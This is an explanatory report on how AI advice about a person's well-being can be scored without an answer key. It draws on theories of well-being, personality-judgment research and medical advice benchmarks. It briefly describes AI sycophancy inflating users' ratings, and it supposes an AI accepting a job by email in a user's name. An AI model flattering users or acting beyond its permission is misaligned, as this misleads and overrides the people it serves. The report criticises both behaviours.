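# How to score judgments about a person's good when there is no answer key

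## Why judgments about a person's good have no answer key

A person's good is what makes that person's life go well for them. Philosophers also call it well-being or welfare, and they distinguish it from moral goodness, since someone who gives money to charity may do the right thing and end up no better off. Parents, doctors and friends judge other people's good all the time. AI systems do too, when a user asks whether to leave a husband or take out a loan. Researchers have begun to score such answers for accuracy. The most ambitious result they could find is that an AI judges a person's good more accurately than that person does. We call this the superiority claim.

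Scoring a judgment normally requires a ground truth, a right answer known independently of the judgment. A spelling test has the dictionary, and a weather forecast has the next day's weather. Nobody has such an answer for a person's good, although people talk as if there were something to get right. In *Naturalism and prescriptivity*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1989) points out that people defend claims about a person's good with evidence and even use them in explanations, as when they say that a man suffers fewer disappointments now that he has a clearer idea of what is good for him.

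### The job offer

A bookkeeper lives in the town where she grew up, as do most of her friends and her father, who is in his seventies. A firm in a distant city offers her similar work for a third more pay. She leans towards staying, but when she describes all this to an AI system, it advises her to go. Was that advice right?

Philosophers have used choices like the bookkeeper's before. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Richard Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt recommended that the professor ask himself which post he would prefer after "cognitive psychotherapy", which Brandt defined, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, as confronting one's desires with the relevant information. This is sensible advice for anyone who has that information, but the bookkeeper and the AI both lack two pieces of it.

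One difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had chosen differently. Suppose a woman asks whether to move away for a new job. She goes, and three years later she is doing well at work and is a little lonely. To judge the advice, someone would have to compare those three years with the three she would have had at home. Her old employer might have gone bankrupt, or she might have married. Asking her does not help much, because she does not know how those years would have gone either.

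The other unknown is which results count as good for her, and how much each one counts. This would remain unknown even if we could watch films of both lives. In one, she has more money and better work, and she sees her father at Christmas. In the other, her job bores her, and she eats with him every Sunday. Two viewers could agree about everything that happens in both films and still disagree about which life is better for her.

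These call for different remedies, so it matters which one a study is trying to supply. Statistics can help with the unseen years. If researchers randomly assign many people to one path or another, they can estimate what each path does on average to people like her, though not what it would have done to her. But no amount of such data can settle how much a Sunday lunch is worth against a promotion, because that depends on a view, stated or not, about what well-being is.

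### What would show that the AI was right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* sorts the main views into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. An investigator would look for different evidence about the bookkeeper under each view.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist would therefore want an hour-by-hour record of how the bookkeeper felt in the city and a matching record for the life at home. If the city total was higher, the AI was right. Her extra pay would count only through the enjoyment it brought, and her belief that she had chosen badly would have no special authority and would enter the sum only as another unpleasant experience.

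The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they thought most valuable while they lay plugged in and unaware of it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a great mistake, because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. The same doubt can arise without a machine. If the bookkeeper is happy in the city partly because she wrongly believes that her old friends miss her, many people say she is not as well off as she feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns, though, against rejecting hedonism because of this one thought experiment, since the intuition behind it may be mistaken.

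Desire theorists hold that a person does well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The view owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people's choices could reveal. The crudest version counts only present desires. If the bookkeeper's strongest desire tonight is to stay, then staying is good for her tonight, and the AI's answer was already wrong when it gave it. Hardly anyone defends this version, because people want things that ruin them. A better version counts desires over a whole life. The evidence would then be what she came to want over the decades and how much of it she got.

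That version also has a problem that matters for the job. Derek Parfit imagined a free and harmless drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for more of it every morning. Taking the drug creates many desires and satisfies them all, yet it is hard to see why anyone should take it. Now suppose that the city makes the bookkeeper want promotions and she then gets them. An investigator who counted only satisfied desires would record a large gain. Some theorists reply that desires about the overall shape of one's life should take priority, but people can form those in ignorance too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, without knowing what either of those lives is like. The bookkeeper may be in a similar position, since she has never lived outside her town.

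Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, make a life better and that their value does not reduce to pleasure or to getting what one wants. On this view, the investigator would check whether she kept close friends and whether she learned and accomplished more than she would have at home. The result could be correct even if she disagreed with it, which is why critics call such theories élitist. Some theorists soften the view by saying that the items on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Others put autonomy on the list, so it also matters whether she thought the move through for herself or simply did as the AI advised.

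According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we know what belongs on the list by reflective judgment, and hedonists and desire theorists have nothing firmer to go on. That seems correct, and it makes the AI's answer hard to mark. The AI and the bookkeeper could predict both lives perfectly and disagree only about how much friendship weighs against achievement, and they would have no instrument to settle the disagreement.

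### The better-informed self

Ideal-adviser theories, a family of desire theories, seem well suited to this difficulty. They say that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want for her. She can then be wrong about her own good, as the monk may be, but the values that determine it are still in some sense hers. Rosati (1995), who calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts, traces them from Henry Sidgwick through John Rawls and Brandt to Railton.

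*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) builds the theory up in steps that show why each condition is added.

1. Something is good for me if and only if I desire it. This fails because I may desire a drug without knowing what it will do to me.
2. Something is good for me if and only if I would desire it given full information about it and its implications. This leaves out the alternatives, and it leaves out whether I can take the information in.
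3. Something is good for me if and only if I would desire it after learning about every life open to me, with the capacity to understand what I learned, having experienced those lives, and choosing means that suit my ends. This makes my good depend on the tastes of someone very unlike me. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose idealised self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard problem says little about what would be good for the labourer.

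Railton's version fixes the last fault by asking the idealised self for advice. Railton wrote in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his actual situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the change with a trip to the cinema. Someone who knows everything would not want to look up the session times, but would still want his ignorant self to look them up.

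On this theory, the bookkeeper's good depends on what an ideal adviser would want for her. The adviser is a version of her who knows from the inside what both lives would be like and reasons without mistakes. If she would want the actual bookkeeper, with the offer letter in front of her, to want to go, the AI was right. Of all the theories, this one seems to give an AI the best chance of judging a person's good better than the person does, because the person and her adviser differ mostly in information and reasoning, and an AI might have more information and reason better than the person.

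Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati, a year later, argued that no such adviser is possible. To compare two lives fairly, she must know what each is like to live, which requires seeing events as the person living that life sees them. But she cannot hold conflicting points of view at once. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, contrasts choosing between two flavours of ice cream with choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Eating licorice ice cream does not change anyone's tastes, but living either of these lives makes a person able to fully appreciate that life and not the other. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no outlook of her own from which to prefer either.

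The job offer has this structure. If the bookkeeper stays, she may come to see her father's last years as the most important part of the decade. If she leaves, she may come to find the town small and wonder how she put up with living there. It is unclear which of these future selves the adviser should resemble.

crazy88 describes a possible solution that Sobel considered, in which the adviser lives one life, undergoes amnesia, lives the next, and recovers every memory at the end. Sobel replied that suddenly remembering a life, with an outlook shaped by all the other lives, may be very unlike living it, so the adviser could still misjudge what she remembers. She might also go mad. It is also unclear which adviser to consult, because the bookkeeper's idealised selves at thirty-five and seventy may give conflicting advice.

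This does less damage than Sobel supposed if we don't require perfection. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the ideal adviser is a vexing idea but doesn't prove it impossible, and he notes that her arguments don't affect theories based only on what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong summary of Sobel's paper, reports a similar reply from Stephen Campbell, that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise. A commenter there suggests that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some the other, the two lives may be incomparable. If so, the question about the job has no right answer, and neither the woman nor the AI has made a mistake.

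crazy88 draws a distinction that matters more for scoring. A philosopher who defines a person's good as the adviser's verdict owes a clear answer in every case. Someone who merely uses an imagined adviser to estimate what is good for a person can live with some error. But an estimate has to be an estimate of something. David Enoch made the point with a watch, in an argument that Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out and disputes: it makes sense to charge the batteries because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, and if it did, every reading would be correct. So why improve a person's desires by informing them, unless there is already a fact about her good for the improved desires to match? Sobel answers that the information is there to acquaint her with what the options would really be like. A careful ice-cream taster cleans her palate between flavours for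 the same reason, and nobody needs to know her favourite in advance. For ice cream this is convincing. The bookkeeper cannot sample ten years in the city and then ten at home, and whichever side is right about the philosophy, nobody can go and ask her adviser.

### The four substitutes

Studies of AI advice therefore score it against something researchers can obtain. In this report, a study's standard of correctness is whatever it treats as the right answer. Studies use four such standards.

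Under expert agreement, a judgment scores well if qualified professionals approve of it or if it satisfies rules they wrote. A panel of career counsellors might read the bookkeeper's message and the AI's reply and say whether they would have given the same advice.

Scoring by crowd agreement means asking many lay people the question and giving credit to an answer they share or prefer. For example, a thousand strangers might read the same exchange and vote on whether the woman in it should go.

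Later endorsement is the person's own verdict after she has lived with the result, so the researchers wait before asking the bookkeeper. It differs from momentary approval, which is the rating she gives the advice on the evening she receives it. Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the case warrants, can inflate that early rating.

A measured outcome is a later state of the person, such as mood, life satisfaction, health or income, recorded with a fixed instrument. For example, she might fill in a questionnaire three years after getting advice, but she isn't asked what she thinks of the advice.

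A hedonist would rely on the mood questionnaire and give the panel little weight. An objective-list theorist might respect the panel if its members had considered more than salaries. An ideal-adviser theorist should see later endorsement as the closest available option, because the woman who answers in three years is a better-informed version of the one who asked. However, she is informed about only one life, and living it has affected her tastes. The measured outcome is only as good as the choice of scale. Simple agreement with what she thinks now is not among the four because it would count every departure from her view as the AI's error, so it could never support the superiority claim.

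### Why the person might know best

The superiority claim conflicts with an old and respectable presumption. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. Outsiders must rely on generalisations, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the particular case. Each person also has the strongest interest in judging their own good correctly.

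Mill's argument has real force in the bookkeeper's case. The AI has a few paragraphs that she typed in one evening. She knows how her father sounded on the phone last week and how low she felt the summer her closest friend was abroad, and she may not have thought to mention either. But the argument is strongest for present feelings and familiar circumstances, and half of her question concerns a life she has never tried. For that half, Mill himself offers a different test. He appealed to competent judges to settle which of two pleasures is more valuable. Sobel credits that test with helping to inspire the full-information theories, which rely on the preference of someone fully acquainted with both options, and the bookkeeper is acquainted with only one of hers.

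The argument is also a comparison between her and one particular judge, the society around her, whose members see her affairs from outside. An AI system with years of her messages would have many more details about her life than a Victorian neighbour had, but it would still not have her feelings. Whether people judge themselves better than others judge them is an empirical question, which psychologists had tested long before chatbots existed.

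### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Even if the AI does know better, it does not follow that the AI should decide. The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and asks the expert who commits it, "what makes you boss?" He was writing about government, where it is tempting to give more power to those who know more about policy. He thinks the question can be answered, and says in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate. In private life, consent can supply the justification for authority that expertise alone does not, so the bookkeeper could let the AI decide if she chose, much as people let a trustee manage their money.

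Theories of well-being do not supply that premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a theory has no direct moral implications, and someone can hold a highly elitist one while rejecting all interference in people's lives for their own good. On some readings, Mill held something close to that view. He thought others could reason or plead with a person about her own affairs but not compel her, and he did not make this depend on her always being right.

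An AI may tell the bookkeeper to take the job in the city. If it used her email to accept the job in her name, that would be wrong even with proof that the city was better for her. Her right to refuse the job is also not evidence that she would be better off at home.

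## What psychology learned from comparing self-judgments with judgments by others

Personality psychologists faced this problem decades before people asked chatbots for advice. They wanted to know whether people describe their own characters more accurately than their friends do, but there is no answer key for character either. Most used the person's own questionnaire answers as the key, though a few rethought this approach. *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) reports that 70% of the personality-assessment studies published in one specialist journal in 2003 used only self-reports. It also quotes an anonymous reviewer who thought self-ratings were the best criterion available, since otherwise "the whole enterprise of personality assessment seriously needs to re-think itself".

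### What "accurate" can mean

The social psychologist Arie Kruglanski (1989), in *The Psychology of Being "Right"*, distinguished three notions of accuracy. A judgment may correspond to a criterion, match the consensus of other judges, or be useful to the person who acts on it. Suppose a colleague calls the bookkeeper timid. To test correspondence, someone could count how often she speaks in meetings. To test consensus, they could ask her other colleagues whether they would call her timid too. The judgment is useful if believing it helps the colleague get on better with her, perhaps because he asks for her opinion in private and she gives it.

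Observers can agree about a person and still be wrong. Everyone in an office may call a woman timid because she has a quiet voice, although she speaks up as often as anybody. Asking her in private may also work well even if a colleague is wrong about why it works.

Scoring by agreement with experts or a crowd tests consensus. Scoring by later endorsement or measured outcomes comes closer to testing correspondence, but someone has to defend the criterion in each case. Consensus is some evidence of accuracy. Two judges who disagree about a trait cannot both be right, so agreement is necessary for accuracy, as *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* (2015) puts it. But agreement is necessary only for both judges to be right. When they disagree, one may still be right, and the superiority claim is about such a pair. Agreement also isn't sufficient for accuracy, because raters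 can share a stereotype.

Some current researchers use several criteria at once. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* (2025) describes a "realistic" approach associated with the psychologist David Funder. Researchers who take this approach assume that there is in principle an objective truth about a person's traits. They approximate it with whatever evidence they can gather, including agreement between the person and others, consensus among the others, and successful prediction of behaviour. This seems sensible, but it leaves open what to conclude when the criteria conflict.

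### When no criterion is good enough

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) had given psychologists a way to validate tests without a trusted criterion. Ordinary validation compares a test with a criterion the investigator already cares about. An employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks will still use a block test if its scores predict job performance. He needs only the correlation between scores and performance, a number that is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

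A psychologist who says that a test measures proneness to anxiety is claiming more than any single observation can show. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. According to Cronbach and Meehl, researchers must investigate it whenever they accept no criterion as entirely adequate to define the quality they want to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots on a certain test figure are compulsively rigid. He asks a psychiatrist to rate the same patients for rigidity. The psychiatrist rates one patient as rigid even though he never counted dots, explaining that the man seemed easy-going but leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Cronbach and Meehl remark that counting dots may be as good a sample of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychologist had called dot counting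 the "test" and the psychiatrist's rating the "criterion", but the data didn't show that the rating was the better measure.

A psychologist can look for a pattern across several measures. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That might show anxiety or academic ambition. But the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, while its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, which makes ambition a poor explanation. The psychologist is confident because a theory of anxiety fits all these results, including the correlations near zero, even though none of the measures is an answer key.

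A measure can become more trusted than the judgments first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect, and their best example is the thermometer. People first trusted mercury because it rose when things felt hotter. They then found that different observers agreed closely on the reading, that samples of one substance melted at nearly the same reading, and that the mercury's height varied almost linearly with the pressure of a gas. Eventually, physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. Today, when a thermometer disagrees with how hot something feels, people trust the thermometer.

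An AI's judgments about a person's good could in principle earn trust in the same way as the thermometer. They might at first mostly agree with people's own judgments, then turn out to be steadier and to fit better with other evidence, such as which decisions people later reverse. But the thermometer was also supported by the theory of heat, while theories of well-being disagree about what should be measured.

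### If the self is the answer key

Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996), in *Comparing the Accuracy of Personality Judgments by the Self and Knowledgeable Others*, made the argument that matters most for AI studies. If researchers use self-report as the standard, no other judge can score higher than the self, because every disagreement counts as the other judge's error.

Using a person's own answers as the key can badly mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose we know the right answers to a hundred yes-or-no questions about a man's habits. The man gets 70 right, and a machine gets 90 right, with mistakes that are independent of his. If we instead mark both by the man's answers, he scores 100. The machine scores 66, because it agrees with him on 63 questions where both are right (90% of 70) and 3 where both are wrong (10% of 30). A machine that got every question right would score 70, while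 one that repeated the man's beliefs about himself would score 100.

Scoring judges against a person's self-report therefore can't show when a judge is more accurate than the person, and it gives higher scores to judges who learn the person's mistakes. An AI developer who trained a system on these scores would be pushing it to repeat the person's errors wherever it could predict them.

Collecting the self-report later or in another form doesn't fully solve the problem. Vazire and Mehl describe a study in which James Shrauger and his colleagues asked people and those close to them to predict events in the people's lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later, the people themselves reported what had happened, and their own predictions proved more accurate than the others'. They may have known better, but a man who thinks of himself as punctual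 may both predict that he will keep his appointments and forget the ones he missed. Vazire and Mehl write that strong conclusions are impossible because the same people supplied both the self-predictions and the reports used to check them.

### Judges against recorded behaviour

Kolar and his colleagues therefore wanted a criterion that came from neither the self nor acquaintances. They collected personality ratings of 140 undergraduates from the students themselves and from acquaintances. Coders watched videos of the students and recorded how they behaved. The researchers then compared how well each set of ratings matched the coded behaviour.

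Single acquaintances did slightly better than the students themselves. When the researchers pooled the ratings of two acquaintances, the advantage became statistically significant. Vazire and Mehl summarise the study with average correlations of .44 for the acquaintances' ratings and .28 for the students' own. Those averages seem to cover only part of the results, so the gap between them is probably a poor guide to the overall difference.

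Pooled ratings have an advantage over self-ratings, because averaging two people's ratings cancels part of each one's random error, and a self-rating comes from only one person. But single acquaintances, whose ratings were not averaged, did at least as well as the students. This refutes the idea that people must always be the best judges of what they are like.

But behaviour in a laboratory may not be typical, and Vazire and Mehl set out to address this objection. They first documented the common view by asking 61 residents of Austin, Texas, how accurately people can predict how often they do various everyday things, and how accurately they can predict this for someone they know well. The residents rated people as significantly better at predicting their own behaviour for 24 of the 25 behaviours, all except laughing.

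They then tested this on 80 students, who rated how much they did each thing compared with the average person. Friends, parents and romantic partners rated the students too. For four days, from Friday to Tuesday, each student carried a small device that recorded for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, without any sign of when it was running. The students could delete clips before handing them over, but hardly any did. Research assistants listened to an average of 300 clips per student and noted whether the student was talking, laughing, watching television and so on. The final analysis included 20 behaviours.

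The students' ratings and the pooled ratings by people close to them both had an average correlation of .26 with the recordings. The average correlation for a single friend's ratings was .23, so pooling explains little of the others' success here.

| Behaviour | Students' own ratings | Pooled ratings by others |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Watching television | .55 | .39 |
| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |
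| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
| Average of all 20 | .26 | .26 |

*Correlations with recorded behaviour, from Vazire and Mehl.*

Although the averages were equal, the students knew more about how much they argued, and their friends and families knew more about how often they went to class. With so few students, Vazire and Mehl had little chance of detecting modest differences on any single behaviour, so the exact list of who knew more about what deserves little weight. But adding either set of ratings to the other improved predictions. The obvious lesson for a designer of AI advice is to combine sources rather than try to show that one is better.

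Vazire and Mehl consider two ways the comparison might have been unfair. The students could, in theory, have behaved so as to confirm what they had just written about themselves, which would have favored the self-ratings. The friends might have had an advantage because the coders, like them, were outside observers. Vazire and Mehl doubt that this helped the friends much, because friends form their impressions over years of acquaintance, while the coders heard half a minute of sound. Many of the people doing the rating also lived in other towns, which makes their success more impressive.

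### How high a perfect judge could score

A correlation of .26 looks feeble, and it would be easy to conclude that nobody knows anyone, themselves included. Part of the shortfall may lie in the recordings. Psychologists describe the random error in a measure by its reliability, which is 1 if repeated measurements would rank people identically and 0 if the scores are pure noise. Random error shrinks every correlation by a predictable amount, which the attenuation formula gives:

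observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the judgment × reliability of the criterion)

In the video study by Kolar and his colleagues, the median reliability of the coded behaviour was .64. A perfect judge, who knew exactly how each student tends to behave and rated without error, would have a true correlation of 1 and a reliability of 1. Even so, that judge's ratings could correlate at most 1 × √(1 × .64) = .80 with the coded behaviour, and a reader who took 1.00 as the maximum would blame the judge for the coders' noise. Dividing the reported average correlations by .80 gives a rough correction, which raises the figure for acquaintances' judgments from .44 to .55 and the figure for self-judgments from .28 to .35.

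The correction applies the same factor to both judges, so it changes the apparent size of the gap between them but not who is ahead. A true gap of .20 would appear as .16 against a criterion with a reliability of .64. If a study compared an AI with the people it advises and used a noisy questionnaire as the criterion, a real advantage could appear too small for the study to detect.

The formula works only if the errors are random and the judge doesn't share them. If the coders and the acquaintances both mistook loudness for confidence, their ratings would agree too well, and the acquaintances could outscore a judge who knew the truth. A self-report key has the same problem. If a man has always wrongly thought he was a good listener, averaging many of his questionnaires would make the key more reliable, but it would also reproduce his mistake more consistently.

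### The computer that knew people from their Likes

The best-known claim that a machine judges people better than people do predates modern chatbots. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) studied 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. They fitted a statistical model to predict the questionnaire scores from the volunteers' Facebook Likes, which show approval of pages about bands, films, brands and other things. They always tested the model on people it had not been fitted to.

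Youyou and colleagues report that the model's predictions correlated .56 with the volunteers' scores, while the ratings by Facebook friends correlated .49. The University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection* gives the result in a more widely repeated form. The model needed ten Likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling, and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes.

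All of these comparisons use the volunteer's own questionnaire as the answer key. The computer predicted people's self-descriptions better than a friend did, but the design could not show whether it judged people more accurately than they judged themselves. The friends were also at a disadvantage, because the model had learned from tens of thousands of self-descriptions how people with certain Likes describe themselves, while a friend described the person she knew. If people tend to flatter themselves in predictable ways, the model could learn to predict the flattery, and a friend who described the person more accurately would score worse.

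Youyou and colleagues also compared the judgments by how well they predicted life outcomes, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. This avoids the problem because the volunteers' self-rated personality scores are no longer the answer key, so the computer can do better than they do. The computer's judgments predicted the outcomes better than the friends' did, and for some outcomes better than the self-ratings.

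But it did not beat the volunteers' knowledge of their own lives. A man can say how much he drinks without working it out from his conscientiousness score. His Likes may also reveal his drinking directly, for example if he has liked a brewery's page, without any inference about his character.

Later work raises a question about the answer key itself. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*, members of the same team describe a "reference group effect". Someone who lives among very tidy people may rate herself as messy, and a fairly messy student in an even messier dormitory may think he is very tidy. The researchers thought this effect makes the scores of friends and partners less alike, so they in effect trusted digital behaviour over self-ratings as a measure of personality, and with that measure the similarity appeared.

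However, friends may like the same page because one of them showed it to the other, so a model that uses Likes could exaggerate how similar they are.

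## Studies that score advice by agreement with experts or written standards

If a person's own answers can't serve as the key, advice can be compared with the judgment of someone qualified. Hospitals judge trainee radiologists by comparing their readings with those of senior colleagues. Researchers have scored advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in much the same way.

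To score the AI's advice to the bookkeeper, researchers could show it to career counsellors alongside a human adviser's reply, without revealing who wrote which. These blind ratings keep the counsellors from marking a reply down because a machine wrote it. Alternatively, the counsellors could write a rubric, a list of what a good reply to her message should do, such as ask about her father's health or compare the cost of living in the two places. Anyone, including another language model, can then check replies against the rubric, so a few hours of the counsellors' time is enough to score thousands of replies.

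Researchers who use such an automated grader usually check how often it gives the same mark as a professional. They also need to know how often two professionals give the same mark, which psychologists call inter-rater agreement, because a grader can't agree with every professional when the professionals disagree with each other.

### Blind ratings of advice on self-discipline

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used blind ratings to compare replies to 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. The replies to each post were the top-voted comment, a comment that had outscored 90% of the others, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each of 161 raters read two posts and scored each post's four replies from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as that the reply was likely to be effective or that it seemed more focused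 on pleasing the person than on objective guidance. The raters then ranked the replies from best to worst overall, and ranked them again while imagining that the person followed the advice for several months.

Both models beat the top-voted comments in both rankings, and the gap was wider when raters thought about the long term. Raters preferred the AI replies even though they could often tell which ones they were. The models might have seen the Reddit threads in training, so three of the researchers rated replies to 20 newer posts, and GPT-4o again beat the top comment.

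Kumar and colleagues also report that GPT-4o did slightly better than the newer GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, and they conclude that progress on general benchmarks does not necessarily lead to better advice. This conclusion seems less well supported than the comparison with Reddit, because the two models nearly tied in the overall ranking and GPT-4o's lead in the long-term ranking was not statistically significant.

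The experts' level of expertise is also unclear. Kumar and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and accepted anyone who reported working as a teacher, counsellor, personal trainer, human-resources officer or similar. They call these people experts "although they may not technically be". A maths teacher may well give sensible advice about procrastination, but the study does not show that he judges such advice better than the forum members who voted on it.

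A smaller follow-up with 49 raters suggests that raters may have rewarded length. A language model revised the top Reddit comments, with instructions to keep the author's voice and make only small changes. The comments still grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and they ranked first overall, ahead of three other kinds of edited advice. When the model had to follow suggestions from the first study's raters and stay close to the original length, the comments averaged 120 words and ranked last. The longer versions may have been better advice, but the study's design can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

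Kumar and colleagues did not follow up with the people who wrote the posts. The ranking for long-term benefit was based on strangers' predictions, and the researchers acknowledge that they measured perceived quality, not changes in behaviour or well-being. They compared the AI's advice only with other people's advice, not with what the posters already thought they should do, so the study doesn't test the superiority claim.

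### Rubrics and the machines that apply them

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known test that uses rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging the replies. For example, a reply to a parent whose baby has a fever might earn credit for asking how old the baby is. The language model GPT-4.1 marks the replies, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

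OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.60 on this test, while GPT-4o had scored 0.32. OpenAI also asked doctors to write replies, and both o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored them. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. Doctors in a clinic can ask questions one at a time, but a reply scores higher on a rubric if it covers everything at once.

The newer HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring procedure adjusts for the length of the reply because length can sway automated graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors with unlimited time and internet access still scored only 43.7 out of 100, against 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians.

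It is odd that doctors scored 43.7 on criteria that other doctors wrote. The doctors who wrote the replies may have made many mistakes, or the criteria may include points that a competent doctor wouldn't think worth writing down. The overall score doesn't show which explanation is right, and the AI's higher score would reflect better medical judgment only if the first one is.

An average score can also hide how little a test covers some conditions. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identifies 332 conversations about mental health in HealthBench. More than a quarter of them concern postpartum depression, while only 0.9% (three conversations) concern psychosis. A model that handles psychosis badly could therefore still get an excellent score.

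OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the latest of these benchmarks, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It comes closer to the bookkeeper's question because it covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies. OpenAI gives the examples of a difficult relationship and a decision about how to approach a challenging situation. It says that these conversations require "respect for people's agency" as well as accuracy. That respect is reasonable to want from an adviser, but a reply can fully respect the bookkeeper's agency and still recommend the wrong city.

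### What agreement between experts implies

Experts often disagree about advice. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies by the company's models to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Their inter-rater agreement on whether a reply was desirable was 71–77%.

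It is possible to work out roughly how accurate such experts are, if one makes some strong assumptions. Suppose that two experts answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the two experts agree on 75% of cases, p is about 0.85. They are both right in about 73 of 100 cases and both wrong in about 2. The equation has another solution, p = 0.15, so choosing 0.85 also assumes that the experts do better than chance.

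Under these assumptions, a perfect judge would agree with each expert only 85% of the time. An AI that agreed with each expert 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, would be right in about 92% of cases, making it more accurate than either expert. No judge can outscore a self-report key in this way. When experts disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and a better judge can be identified if it agrees with each expert more often than they agree with each other.

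But 85% is optimistic. Two experts who know the answer in the same half of the cases and toss a coin in the other half would agree on all the easy cases and half of the hard ones. That again makes 75% agreement, but each expert would be right only 75% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether replies met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They mostly agreed about clearly good or clearly bad replies and disagreed about borderline ones. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas judged the quality of the replies from the same physicians' marks.

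Chance also produces a good deal of agreement. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases. Agreement of 78% is only about 13 percentage points higher.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked at why the physicians disagreed. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion they were applying explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out relevant information or was ambiguously worded. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Even missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it remains unexplained.

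One counsellor may tell the bookkeeper to go because he assumes that her father is in good health, and another may tell her to stay because he assumes that her father is in poor health. A single question would settle that disagreement. If they disagree because one cares more about careers and the other about family, more information won't help. Saying that each of them is right 85% of the time also makes no sense without a theory of well-being that specifies what they are right about.

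The agreement rate alone can't show whether experts are disagreeing about a question that has a right answer or one that has none. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a finding that pathologists reach the expected diagnosis for breast biopsies only 75.3% of the time, and for borderline cases 48% of the time. Yet the pathologists are examining a tissue sample, and there is a fact about whether it is cancerous.

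### When all the experts make the same mistake

The calculation above assumed that experts make their errors independently. They often don't, because they attend the same courses and read the same textbooks. Suppose career counsellors all underestimate how much people miss their families after a move. Out of 100 people, they advise 90 correctly and wrongly tell the other 10 to go. Researchers then use the counsellors' answers as the key to test two AI systems, one that always gives the right advice and one that has learned to imitate counsellors.

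| Judge | Cases actually right | Score against the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100 | 90 |
| Imitator of the experts | 90 | 100 |

*A made-up example in which all experts share an error in 10 of 100 cases.*

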